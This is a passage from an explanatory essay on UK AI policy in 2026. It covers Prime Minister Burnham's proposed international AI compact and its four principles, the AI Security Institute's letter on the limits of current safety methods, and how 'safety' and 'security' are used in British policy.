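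He proposed four principles for the agreement. People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Only the last principle clearly mentions deliberate misuse, and the first applies even when nobody intends harm.

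Burnham was acting partly on the advice of the AI Security Institute. At his request, the government published the institute's letter about the growing risks, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

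The appeal is strong evidence that Britain did not abandon AI safety when it changed the institute's name. The government had left loss of control out of its press release on the renaming, but twenty-one months later the prime minister made it his main message and used the word "safety" for it. Burnham may have been responding to the incidents of 2026 rather than continuing an older policy, so his appeal is weaker evidence of what the government intended in 2025.

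Security also remained important. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The latest budget had added £500 million for purposes that included testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools and hospitals.

The proposed compact brings back the word "safety", but none of its four principles mentions discrimination or unequal treatment, and the promise that AI will be a "force for good" is too general to commit a government to studying them. "Safety" in the compact therefore covers less than it did in the institute's 2023 founding paper, which included effects on society, but more than "security" does in the German division of work, where that word mainly covers computer systems.

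Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which could matter most to partners with few evaluators of their own. Some had already made agreements with it. UK AISI announced closer cooperation with Australia's institute in May 2026, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on making sure companies develop advanced AI safely. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
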